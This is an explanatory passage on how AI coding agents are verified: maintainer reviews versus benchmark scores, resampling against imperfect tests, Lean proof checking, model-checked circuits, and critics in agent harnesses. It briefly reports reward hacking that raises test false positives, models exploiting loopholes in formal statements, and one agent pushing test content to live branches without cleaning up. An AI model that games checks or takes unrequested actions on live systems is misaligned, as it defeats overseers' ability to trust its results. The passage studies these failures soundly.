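
People disagree about code, so METR needed to know how often these maintainers would reject a patch that was good enough. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although they rated the average one as about 90% of the way to being ready. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

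After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the maintainers accepted about two in five of the agents' passing patches and about two in three of the human ones.

METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline, which matters because that baseline is based on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%, and that range alone would put the adjusted gap between roughly 15 and 30 points. The gap is very likely real, but its size is uncertain. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer made all the decisions.

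The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the issue or had bugs, it solved the issue but broke something else, or its code quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches also failed to solve the issue. Claude 4 Opus got only a few more patches accepted, but many that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

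A patch rejected for style doesn't show a fault in the tests the way a missed bug does, because nobody wrote them to measure style. It is closer to what Krentsel and colleagues call a requirement gap. Style rejections probably explain much of the difference between METR's results and those of SWE-ABS, which counted only wrong behavior. They can't explain all of it, because METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being ready, and the adjusted scores were still about half the automated ones.

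METR also estimated the length of task that each model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. These estimates are rough because few SWE-bench tasks take very long. METR also found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but this mostly disappeared when it included only models that were the best available at their release.

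The most important caveat is that the agents had no chance to revise. A human contributor usually submits a patch, gets comments and tries again, and the human patches in the study had already been through that process. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks that better instructions could fix many of the complaints about quality. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also do better. Still, the study shows that a developer who took a 60% score to mean that 60% of the issues needed no more work would have been badly wrong.

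### What happens when an agent keeps trying

Developers often let an agent try again until something passes. Suppose each independent attempt is correct and passes with probability $p$, and is wrong but passes with probability $q$. Otherwise it fails, and the harness asks for another. To accept a correct answer on attempt $k$, the harness has to see $k-1$ failures and then a correct pass, which has probability $(1-p-q)^{k-1}p$. Adding this up over $K$ attempts gives

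$$P(\text{accepts a correct answer}) = \frac{p}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^K\right].$$

The chance of accepting a wrong answer is the same expression with $q$ in place of the $p$ on top. The bracket is the chance that anything passes at all, and it cancels when one asks what share of accepted answers is correct:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

$K$ has dropped out. With $p = 0.10$ and $q = 0.02$, the share is $0.10/0.12$, or 83%, however many attempts the agent makes.

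| Attempts allowed | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 88.0% |
| 5 | 39.4% | 7.9% | 52.8% |
| 10 | 60.1% | 12.0% | 27.9% |
| 20 | 76.9% | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| 50 | 83.2% | 16.6% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 83.3% | 16.7% | less than 0.1% |

Making ten attempts instead of one raises the success rate from 10% to 60%. But the rate of accepted wrong answers grows in the same proportion, and success levels off at 83% with further attempts. If the verifier never accepted a wrong answer ($q = 0$), 50 attempts would succeed 99.5% of the time.

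The ceiling exists because an accepted answer has passed the tests once, whether it was the first attempt or the hundredth. The 99 failures before it don't make it more likely to be correct. If anything, they suggest that the problem is hard, which makes the accepted answer less likely to be correct.

Training on the same tests can do more damage than independent resampling. Resampling only finds false positives that the model already produces, while training can raise $q$ itself, as in the reward-hacking experiments.

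### Why the ceiling is lower on hard problems

Let $r$ be the share of attempts that are correct. If the tests accept every correct answer and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones, then $p = r$ and $q = (1-r)\alpha$. In the example above, $r$ is 10% and $\alpha$ is about 2.2%. If the tests stay the same and only the difficulty changes, the ceiling is 98% when half the attempts are correct, 31% when one in a hundred is, and about 4% when one in a thousand is. On the hardest problem, almost every attempt is wrong, so the tests accept more wrong answers than correct ones even though $\alpha$ is small.

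People most want to use many attempts on hard problems, since easy ones pass almost immediately. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) calculates how much repeated attempts can help, using values estimated for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. It classes 58% of the exercises as easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. This limits accuracy to 96% on an easy exercise and 37% on a hard one, however many attempts are made.

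For each exercise, the share of passing programs that are correct stays constant, but across the whole set it falls as attempts continue. About 84% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are correct. By the third attempt, 97% of the exercises still without a passing program are hard, and only about 42% of the programs that pass on that attempt are correct. If the model keeps going until every exercise has a passing program, 72% of those programs are correct.

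Whether another attempt is worth making also depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong accepted answer scores $-c$, and no answer scores 0, one more attempt has an expected value of $p - cq$. For $p = 0.10$ and $q = 0.02$, this is positive on every attempt when $c$ is below 5, so there would be no reason to stop if computation were free. When $c$ is above 5, it is negative and no attempt is worth making. The best number of attempts falls between these extremes only when nobody knows in advance which problems are hard. With the Llama values and $c = 1$, a second attempt is worth making on average, but a third isn't.

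### The experiments of 2024

Stroebl and colleagues also tested this on real programs. HumanEval and a similar set of exercises called MBPP each come with a modest number of tests. They used those tests as the verifier, and far more thorough versions written by other researchers as an approximation of ground truth. Each model made at least 200 attempts per exercise on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

Weaker models had a larger share of passing programs that were wrong, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families. If a weak model's passing programs are correct 80% of the time, and a strong model is correct 85% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can't catch up by trying again, even with unlimited computation. For this reason, several of the models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts.

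A typical false positive came from an exercise that asks for the positive numbers in a list. One program converted every number to an integer, so 2.5 would become 2, but it passed because the standard tests used only integers. False positives also tended to be written less well than correct programs, for instance by ignoring naming rules stated in the prompt.

The researchers shuffled each model's 200 attempts 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every possible limit on attempts. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct answer, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero. But the Code Llama models' false positive rate rose much more slowly with further attempts, so they benefited from many more attempts when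 the penalty was low. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

Their results depend heavily on the quality of the tests, and they note that a subset of exercises with poor tests drives most of the effect. The models are also old now. A current model would get most of these exercises right the first time, so $p$ would be close to 1 and resampling would help little. The formula still applies to harder work, with different numbers.

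Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had reached a much more optimistic conclusion a few months earlier in *Large Language Monkeys*. They ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, up to 250 times on each task in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. It solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt result at the time was 43%. Five attempts with DeepSeek also solved more tasks for less money than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek solved 29.6% for $10.80, compared with 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

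The two papers measure different things. Brown and colleagues mainly report *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, and on SWE-bench Lite "correct" means that the patch passes the hidden tests. The same tests therefore pick the winner and grade it, so a false positive counts as a success. Repeated attempts make this worse. Take a bug that a model can't fix at all, but where 1% of its wrong patches happen to pass. The chance that at least one of 250 attempts passes is

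$$1 - 0.99^{250} \approx 92\%,$$

and the benchmark would usually record the bug as solved. Nobody can tell from the published totals how many of the 56% are like this. Later work on SWE-bench's tests suggests that some are, and probably a larger share than among single attempts.

Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks gave inconsistent results when they reran the tests on the same patch. Two of those tasks involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a patch that doesn't sort them can pass on one run and fail on another. Their results changed little when they removed the inconsistent tasks. They also found that in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

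Repeated attempts help less when there is no automatic check to pick out the correct answer. In the same study, Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of a set of math problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. Majority voting and a separate scoring model selected a correct answer for only about 41% of the problems with either number of attempts, because an answer that appears once in a thousand attempts will never win a vote.

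### When more attempts help

An agent fixing a new bug has no hidden tests to help it select a patch. Unless the project's existing tests happen to cover the bug, someone, often the agent, has to write new ones. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this. Agents wrote tests for 619 tasks, and the researchers ran those tests on 82,579 patches that the official tests had already sorted into correct and incorrect. The official tests also contain errors, although the researchers first screened out tasks whose tests looked weak or too specific.

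| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column is the share of tasks where an agent's tests reproduced the bug, accepted the developers' fix and every correct patch, and rejected every wrong one. This standard is strict because an average task has about 133 patches to judge, and one mistake fails the task. The two middle columns matter more for resampling. GPT-5.6-sol's tests accept about half of the correct patches and at most 11% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of a little over 4. If half of an agent's attempts are correct, about 81% of the patches that pass would be correct. If only a tenth of the attempts are correct, about a third of the passing patches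 would be. These figures are rough because the tests' accuracy varies a lot between tasks.

In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when its settings listed several default addresses. The agent's tests failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix, which is the usual sign of a good test. But they did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so a wrong patch passed. They also required an error message for an empty list, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so a correct patch failed.

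False negatives are much less harmful than false positives when the agent can easily make more attempts. Tests that randomly reject half of the correct patches halve $p$. The agent can make up for that with more attempts, but the ceiling also falls unless $q$ is zero. The exception is a test like pylint's, which rejects every solution that doesn't use one particular function name. If the model never produces that name, $p$ is zero and further attempts can only add false positives.

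The optimistic conclusion of *Large Language Monkeys* holds when $q$ is tiny compared with $p$. Proof checkers come close to meeting this condition, and so do thorough tests on problems the model solves fairly often. The conclusion also holds when mistakes do little harm, for example because a person reads every patch before merging it, though reading bad patches takes time too. Stroebl and colleagues' conclusion applies to tests that check too little, problems near the limit of what the model can do, and code that goes straight into use, and security fixes can involve all three.

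A developer who has reached the ceiling needs a better check rather than more attempts. In the worked example, suppose the harness adds a second check that accepts 90% of correct answers and 25% of the wrong ones that got past the first. Then $p$ falls from 0.10 to 0.09 and $q$ from 0.02 to 0.005, and the ceiling rises from 83% to about 95%. The agent needs about a quarter more attempts on average to get an answer accepted. The second check has to catch errors that the first misses. Adding more text passwords to the test suite, for example, would not have stopped it from accepting all 25 faulty Django patches.

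## What a proof checker settles and what it leaves open

Repeated attempts help only up to a limit, because tests accept some wrong programs. A proof checker almost removes that limit, at least for problems that someone can state formally. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes a statement and a proof of it, and a program checks every step of the proof.

### How Lean's kernel works

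Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type, so checking a proof is a kind of type checking. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function `h` that takes any proof `p` of P and returns `h p`, a proof of Q.

A small program called the *kernel* checks the proof. For `h p`, it works out what `p` proves and confirms that this is exactly the P that `h` requires. A long proof consists of many such steps, and each can use only axioms and results that the kernel has already checked.

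Lean has tools that search for proofs and fill in routine steps, but the kernel still has to check every proof they produce, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. The kernel therefore rejects a faulty proof whether a tool, a person or a language model wrote it. It checks longer proofs more slowly but just as strictly, whereas a human referee is more likely to miss something in them.

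An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, which Lean treats as an extra axiom. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list should contain only three standard ones. Under these axioms, roughly, statements that imply each other are equal, one can pick an element from any nonempty type, and equivalent objects become equal once a definition groups them together.

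Lean's error messages can also guide a model's next attempt. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, gave 14 models up to 32 tries at each theorem, either as independent attempts or as revisions based on Lean's errors. On 50 competition problems, the models solved an average of 7.7 percentage points more by revising than by making independent attempts. On 50 theorems that relied on new definitions, they solved an average of 1.4 points fewer by revising, with results ranging from a gain of 22 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to a loss of 24 for Gemini 3 Flash. The harness rejected any attempt containing `sorry` and attached each proof to the original statement, so a model couldn't succeed by proving something easier.

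### A proved statement that misses its author's meaning

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n \ge 3$. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version that requires only that $a$, $b$ and $c$ be natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this version is false. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but nobody can prove it, and whoever wrote it will probably find out why.

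A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose the author adds the missing conditions but types `c < 0` instead of `0 < c`:

```
theorem fermat : ∀ a b c n : ℕ,
    n ≥ 3 → 0 < a → 0 < b → c < 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n :=
  fun a b c n _ _ _ hc => absurd hc (Nat.not_lt_zero c)
```

No natural number is below zero, so nothing meets the conditions and the theorem is trivially true. The last line is a complete proof, and the kernel will accept it. The theorem has the right name and looks almost correct, but it proves nothing about Fermat's equation.

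A finished proof is good evidence that a statement isn't too strong, but it doesn't help rule out that the statement is too weak. Repeated attempts make this worse, because a model has only a tiny chance of proving a famous theorem on any one try, while a loophole in the statement allows a one-line proof. The model will almost certainly find the loophole first.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics, already had a definition of it that amounts to

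$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}:\quad \zeta(s) = 0,\;\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\;\; s \ne 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The negative even numbers are the well-understood "trivial" zeros. The definition also excludes 1, where $\zeta$ is undefined, because Lean requires every function to return a value for every input.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof had about 17 million lines of Lean and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of it. Ordinary refereeing could not have established that the proof was correct. If each theorem or lemma had a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing an error that the referees missed, the chance that all of them were right would be about 0.03%.

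The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, using four criteria that Xena had published the week before. Most of the details come from Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The table separates what machines did from what people had to confirm or accept.

| Question | What machines checked | What people confirmed or accepted |
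|---|---|---|
| Is the statement the Riemann hypothesis? | Nothing directly | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted Mathlib's statement, and readers went through the definitions |
| Does the code compile? | All 175,187 files compile without errors | Dozens of people got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two tools matched the theorem to a separate file that imports only Mathlib | The separate file states the right theorem |
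| Does it assume anything extra? | It uses only the three standard axioms | The axioms are acceptable |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent ones accepted the proof | The checkers don't all share a fault |

The comparison with a separate file matters because a library this large could define its own version of the hypothesis, or change how Lean reads a symbol, so that the last line looked right but meant something else. Sutherland also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, which rules out a tampered definition of $\zeta$. The kernels checked an exported copy of the proof that contains no runnable code, so nothing in Alpöge's files could interfere with the check.

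The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that let Lean's kernel accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. An unrelated bug let an old version of nanoda, an independent checker, accept it too. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. But nanoda caught the other kernel faults that a search found soon afterwards, so a second checker seems worth running.

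Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that it comes with a proof that whatever it accepts holds in a model built from set theory. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, but it doesn't rule out compiler bugs, and it assumes that the set theory is consistent. Few mathematicians would worry about that assumption. Lean's logic is known to be consistent exactly when standard set theory with some additional assumptions about very large infinite sets is consistent, a result that Bresolin and Mamino (2026) refine in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*.

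Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's supervision, so it helped to produce both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and one of the programs that checked it. Nobody had to rely on Claude's judgement of its own work, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, and kernels written by other people also accepted the Riemann proof.

The statement is only one line, but checking it also requires checking Mathlib's definition of $\zeta$. If that definition had mistakenly made $\zeta$ equal to 1 everywhere, the hypothesis would be trivially true. But the definition was already in use. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the statement to Mathlib and also used the same body of definitions to prove a classical theorem about primes. Maier also reports that the new proof, combined with earlier Lean work,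 yields Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the hypothesis. Robin's inequality doesn't mention $\zeta$, so anyone who doubts the definition can examine that simpler statement instead.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the earlier one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that it proved exactly the same statements and that all six kernels he ran accepted it. The statement that people had to review was unchanged.

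The certificate covers only what the theorems state. Four of them cover the generalized Riemann hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions, though mathematicians often use that name for a much broader claim. A certificate also does not explain the proof. Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but are still working out why, and on November 22 Rubinstein's 265-page draft of a readable account still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

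### Circuits that a model checker has to approve

Engineers can use the same loop when a specification describes how a device should behave over time. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a reasoning model designs digital circuits from specifications in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually".

One specification describes a completion detector for 27 clients. The circuit may switch its output on only after every client has signaled at least once since the output was last on. A correct circuit records which clients have signaled, switches its output on when all 27 have, and then clears the record.

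The loop has four steps:

1. The model reads the specification and writes a circuit in Verilog, a standard hardware language.
2. A program called a *model checker* examines every possible run of the circuit, including infinitely long ones. (The "model" in its name is the circuit, not a language model.)
3. If every run obeys the specification, the loop ends with a proof. Otherwise, the model checker returns a *counterexample*, a particular run that breaks a rule.
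4. The language model reads the counterexample and repairs the circuit.

If the model failed to clear the detector's memory, the counterexample could be a run in which all 27 clients signal in the first cycle and none signal in the second, yet the output stays on.

The researchers used all 1,586 specifications from a 2025 competition for circuit-writing programs.

| Solver | First attempt | After one counterexample round | After two |
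|---|---|---|---|
| ltlsynt (competition winner) | 1,297 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the specifications, compared with 82% for the best conventional program. The improvement from counterexamples may come partly from having more attempts, since the table has no comparison with fresh attempts. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications.

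The loop can also prove that a specification is impossible, which LLM-Modulo cannot do. For example, no circuit can always predict its next input. In such cases, the language model writes a module that acts as the circuit's environment and makes every possible circuit violate the specification, and the model checker verifies this. Of the 1,392 specifications GPT-5.5 initially solved, 752 were impossible.

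The guarantee is weaker when the researchers ask for one design that works for any number of clients. No algorithm can verify such designs in general, so they check each design at particular sizes, up to the largest in the competition. A design that passes is proven correct at those sizes, but the claim that it works at every size is inferred from a sample, much as it would be with ordinary tests.

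### GPU programs and the hardware they run on

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) applies Lean to GPU kernels, the small, fast programs that run on graphics chips and do most of the computation in AI. These kernels are unrelated to Lean's own kernel. Each comes with a reference version in PyTorch, a popular AI library, that is slower but much easier to read.

In one example, a program of about 300 lines multiplies two matrices using 32 threads that share memory. It needs a barrier, an instruction that makes each thread wait until the others have finished reading. Without the barrier, one thread may overwrite data that another is still using. The program can still pass every test with the barrier missing, because on a given chip the reads may happen to finish in time. LARK rejects this version because the chip's rules allow the overwrite to happen before the read finishes, and it reports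 the two threads that conflict.

LARK first translates the program into Lean, using fixed definitions of what each instruction does. Lean then checks that threads can't interfere with one another. Next, an agent divides the program into segments and proves that the divided version is equivalent to the original. Finally, agents prove that the segments match the PyTorch reference. If an agent makes a wrong step, the proof fails.

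The theorem for a program $K$ and a reference $S$ is

$$\forall x\,\forall\sigma:\;\; \mathrm{In}(\sigma, x) \;\Rightarrow\; K_M(\sigma)\ \text{finishes and}\ \mathrm{Out}(K_M(\sigma)) = S(x).$$

Here $x$ is an input, $\sigma$ is a starting state of the chip, and $\mathrm{In}(\sigma,x)$ means that $\sigma$ holds $x$ in the agreed place. The theorem therefore covers every input and every such starting state, but only for chips that behave like the machine model $M$. People still have to trust four parts.

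| Trusted part | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Machine model | Memory, threads and barriers on the real chip behave as the model describes |
| Meaning of each instruction | Each instruction computes what its Lean definition says, and the translator combines them correctly |
| Task specification | The Lean version of the PyTorch reference means the same as the original |
| Interface | The surrounding software puts data where the program expects it and keeps separate regions from overlapping |

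People decide these parts before any program arrives, and agents write none of them. This arrangement is stronger than VeriMAP's, where the planning model writes the checks.

LARK used Claude Opus 5.5 to verify all five harder programs in a benchmark and the open model GLM 5.3 to verify 10 of the 12 simpler ones. It also verified nine of ten programs from widely used AI software. The tenth had a previously unknown bug in which threads interfered with one another.

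As with VAL and the heavy block, a proof can be correct for the model even when the program fails on a real machine. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real chips round. In the 16-bit format that AI programs often use, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. A program that added 4,096 ones in that format, one at a time, would therefore return 2,048 instead of the 4,096 its theorem gives. Zhang and colleagues leave rounding to ordinary tests. Their model also assumes unlimited memory, so a proof can't rule out that the program writes outside its allocated memory.

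### Is the statement easier to review than the solution?

Even a sound checker leaves the requirement gap and the model gap open. Defenders of formal methods reply that a checker is still a great improvement, because a short statement is much easier to review than a long solution. Their best case is the Riemann hypothesis, where experts could review one line and its definitions instead of a proof of 17 million lines.

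It worked so well because mathematicians had already written, vetted and used those definitions. The reply is weaker for new or specialized subjects. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions.

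Xena considers the proof the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly. As with Fermat's theorem, this evidence rules out only one kind of error. If a definition had wrongly left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and Axiom couldn't have proved it. A definition that was too loose and let in extra groups would make the theorem weaker than intended but still provable.

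Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the result the paper advertises. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

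Engineering specifications may not be short. The formal description of the completion detector is about as long as the circuit, and probably harder for most engineers to read. *Natural Synthesis* also lets designers describe a circuit in ordinary English, which a model can translate into temporal logic. It reports results comparable to those from starting with a formal specification. Someone still has to compare the translation with the request. If the model misreads "after every client has signaled" as "after any client has signaled", it can design a circuit that switches on too early, and the model checker will prove that the circuit meets the mistranslated specification.

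## When an agent should be checked, and by whom

Whatever kind of check they use, developers have to decide when to pay for it and who should run it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, published in October 2026, compares 17 ways of arranging this.

### Seventeen designs in four layers

Researchers at Cornell and Alibaba used 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work from the command line on jobs such as setting up a web server, and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified. They planned three attempts per task for each of seven coding models under each design. The designs differ mainly in when they act.

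Before the agent starts, *initial instructions* tell it to run its finished work as a user would, read the real output and fix whatever is wrong. The researchers put them either in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or in the user's request.

*Reminders* arrive while the agent works, either right after it edits a file or every few turns. Agents had plenty of room to check their work more often, since a recognizable check followed only 6% to 14% of turns with an edit in ordinary Terminal-Bench runs.

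With a *completion gate*, the harness sends the agent one message when it first tries to stop, then accepts its next attempt to finish. Some messages are instructions to reread the changes, and others are instructions to run them. The bluntest is a claim that an automated verification pass has found the task incomplete, although no such pass has taken place.

In *independent review*, a separate critic checks the agent's work. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a fairly cheap model. It starts in a fresh context with the task and either the agent's changes or the full record of the agent's work. It lists the requirements, tests each one in the agent's sandbox, and approves or objects, but it may not alter the work. If the critic objects, the agent gets its findings and revises the work, and the harness accepts the revision without another review.

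The table gives the range of average gains in each layer, in percentage points. Costs are multiples of the cost of running the agent without the added check, and include the critic and any revisions.

| Layer | Designs | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench Verified | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 2 | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
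| Reminders | 3 | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gates | 8 | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76 for rejections | 1.48–1.56 for rejections |
| Independent review | 4 | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

The best critic designs gave the largest average gains at a modest extra cost. Instructions and reminders were cheaper but generally helped less. On SWE-bench Verified, a false rejection gained 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the best critic, but it raised the cost by about half over running the agent alone because the agent searched for faults without knowing where they were. After a rejection written as if from the user, models typically took another 12 to 19 steps.

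In one Terminal-Bench task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates on lines containing an internet address. It tested its pattern and declared it finished. The critic then tried a line where the date came before the address, and the pattern missed the date. The model fixed the pattern and passed the task. In a run without the critic, the same model failed the task even though all 39 of its own tests had succeeded.

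More review raised accuracy further. On Terminal-Bench, the agent reached 62.7% accuracy with one critic, at $0.47 per attempt. Four critics working separately on the same version raised this to 65.8% at $0.62, and four successive rounds of review raised it to 66.1% at $0.77. Four critics cost less than four rounds because the agent revises only once, after receiving all the objections.

### How much the gains vary

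The averages hide large differences. Each cell below gives the change on Terminal-Bench, then on SWE-bench Verified, for one design from each layer.

| Model | Instruction in system prompt | Reminder after edits, system role | Early false rejection | Critic that sees the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +7.1 / +1.1 | +7.1 / +4.6 | +8.3 / +2.3 | +19.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +8.0 / −2.3 | +12.0 / 0.0 | +8.0 / +1.1 | +10.7 / +4.6 |
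| GLM-5.2 | +6.0 / +6.9 | +2.4 / +5.7 | 0.0 / +11.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.0 / +2.3 | 0.0 / +3.4 | +17.9 / +4.6 | +9.5 / +6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | +4.8 / +4.6 | +1.2 / −2.3 | +1.2 / +9.2 | +3.6 / +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −2.4 / +2.3 | −2.4 / −1.1 | 0.0 / +3.4 | −1.2 / +17.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.0 / +12.6 | +4.8 / +14.9 | +7.1 / +11.5 | +7.1 / +13.8 |

Much of this is probably noise. The SWE-bench changes are multiples of about 1.15 points, which suggests 87 runs per model and design. A gain of 3.4 points would then be three extra successes. If the runs were independent, the standard error on a single model's change would be around seven points.

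The baseline scores may also be too low. Qwen3.8-Max gained at least four points on Terminal-Bench under all 17 designs, including one that only asked it to reread its changes, and MiniMax-M2.5 gained under all 17 on SWE-bench Verified. These models may benefit from any prompting at all, but a baseline that was low by chance would produce the same pattern. The researchers adjusted their SWE-bench tasks after seeing how the unassisted models did, partly to include tasks with room for improvement. If those runs also served as the baseline, some of every gain is regression to the mean. Comparisons between designs are less affected because the designs share a baseline, although one critic design on Terminal-Bench starts from 56.8% while the others start from 55.1%.

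Critics lowered a model's score less often than completion gates did, in 5 of 56 combinations of model and design across both benchmarks, compared with 27 of 112 for gates. The largest drop with a gate was 10.7 points, for DeepSeek V4-Flash.

One reason to expect this is that a gate reopens all work, including work that was already right, whereas a critic leaves alone the work it approves. In one gated run, Kimi-K2.7-Code was asked to double-check a deployment, and it pushed test content to the live branches and never removed it. It failed the task, which it had passed without the gate. Kimi also accounts for a large part of the critics' success on SWE-bench Verified, where it gained 14 to 21 points. For the other six models, the critics' average gains range from 1.9 to 4.8 points.

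People also compared games, 3D scenes and other visual work on 18 tasks, without knowing which version had been through a check. A setup's net preference is the share of comparisons it won against the unassisted agent minus the share it lost. Instructions and reminders each scored −3.2 points, an early request to recheck scored +2.7, and the critics scored between +13.2 and +23.8. The critics' scores are high largely because of one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored between +71 and +92 with a critic. The other six models averaged between +4 and +13.

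### Why a separate critic helps

The critic's success doesn't show that models can check their own work, even though the critic is a language model, because it differs from a self-reviewing agent in several ways at once. It is usually a different model, it hasn't seen the conversation that produced the work, it has a long and deliberately hostile prompt, and it runs its own tests. By the earlier information argument, the test results can add information that rereading can't, whereas the fresh context might only help the critic make better use of evidence the agent already had.

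Some of the 17 designs help to separate these explanations. The false rejection carries no information about whether the work is correct, so it is a rough control for extra effort. Its early form gained 6.0 and 6.2 points on the two benchmarks. Extra effort could therefore account for most of the critic's gain in accuracy, but not for its lower cost, which must come from the timing and content of its objections.

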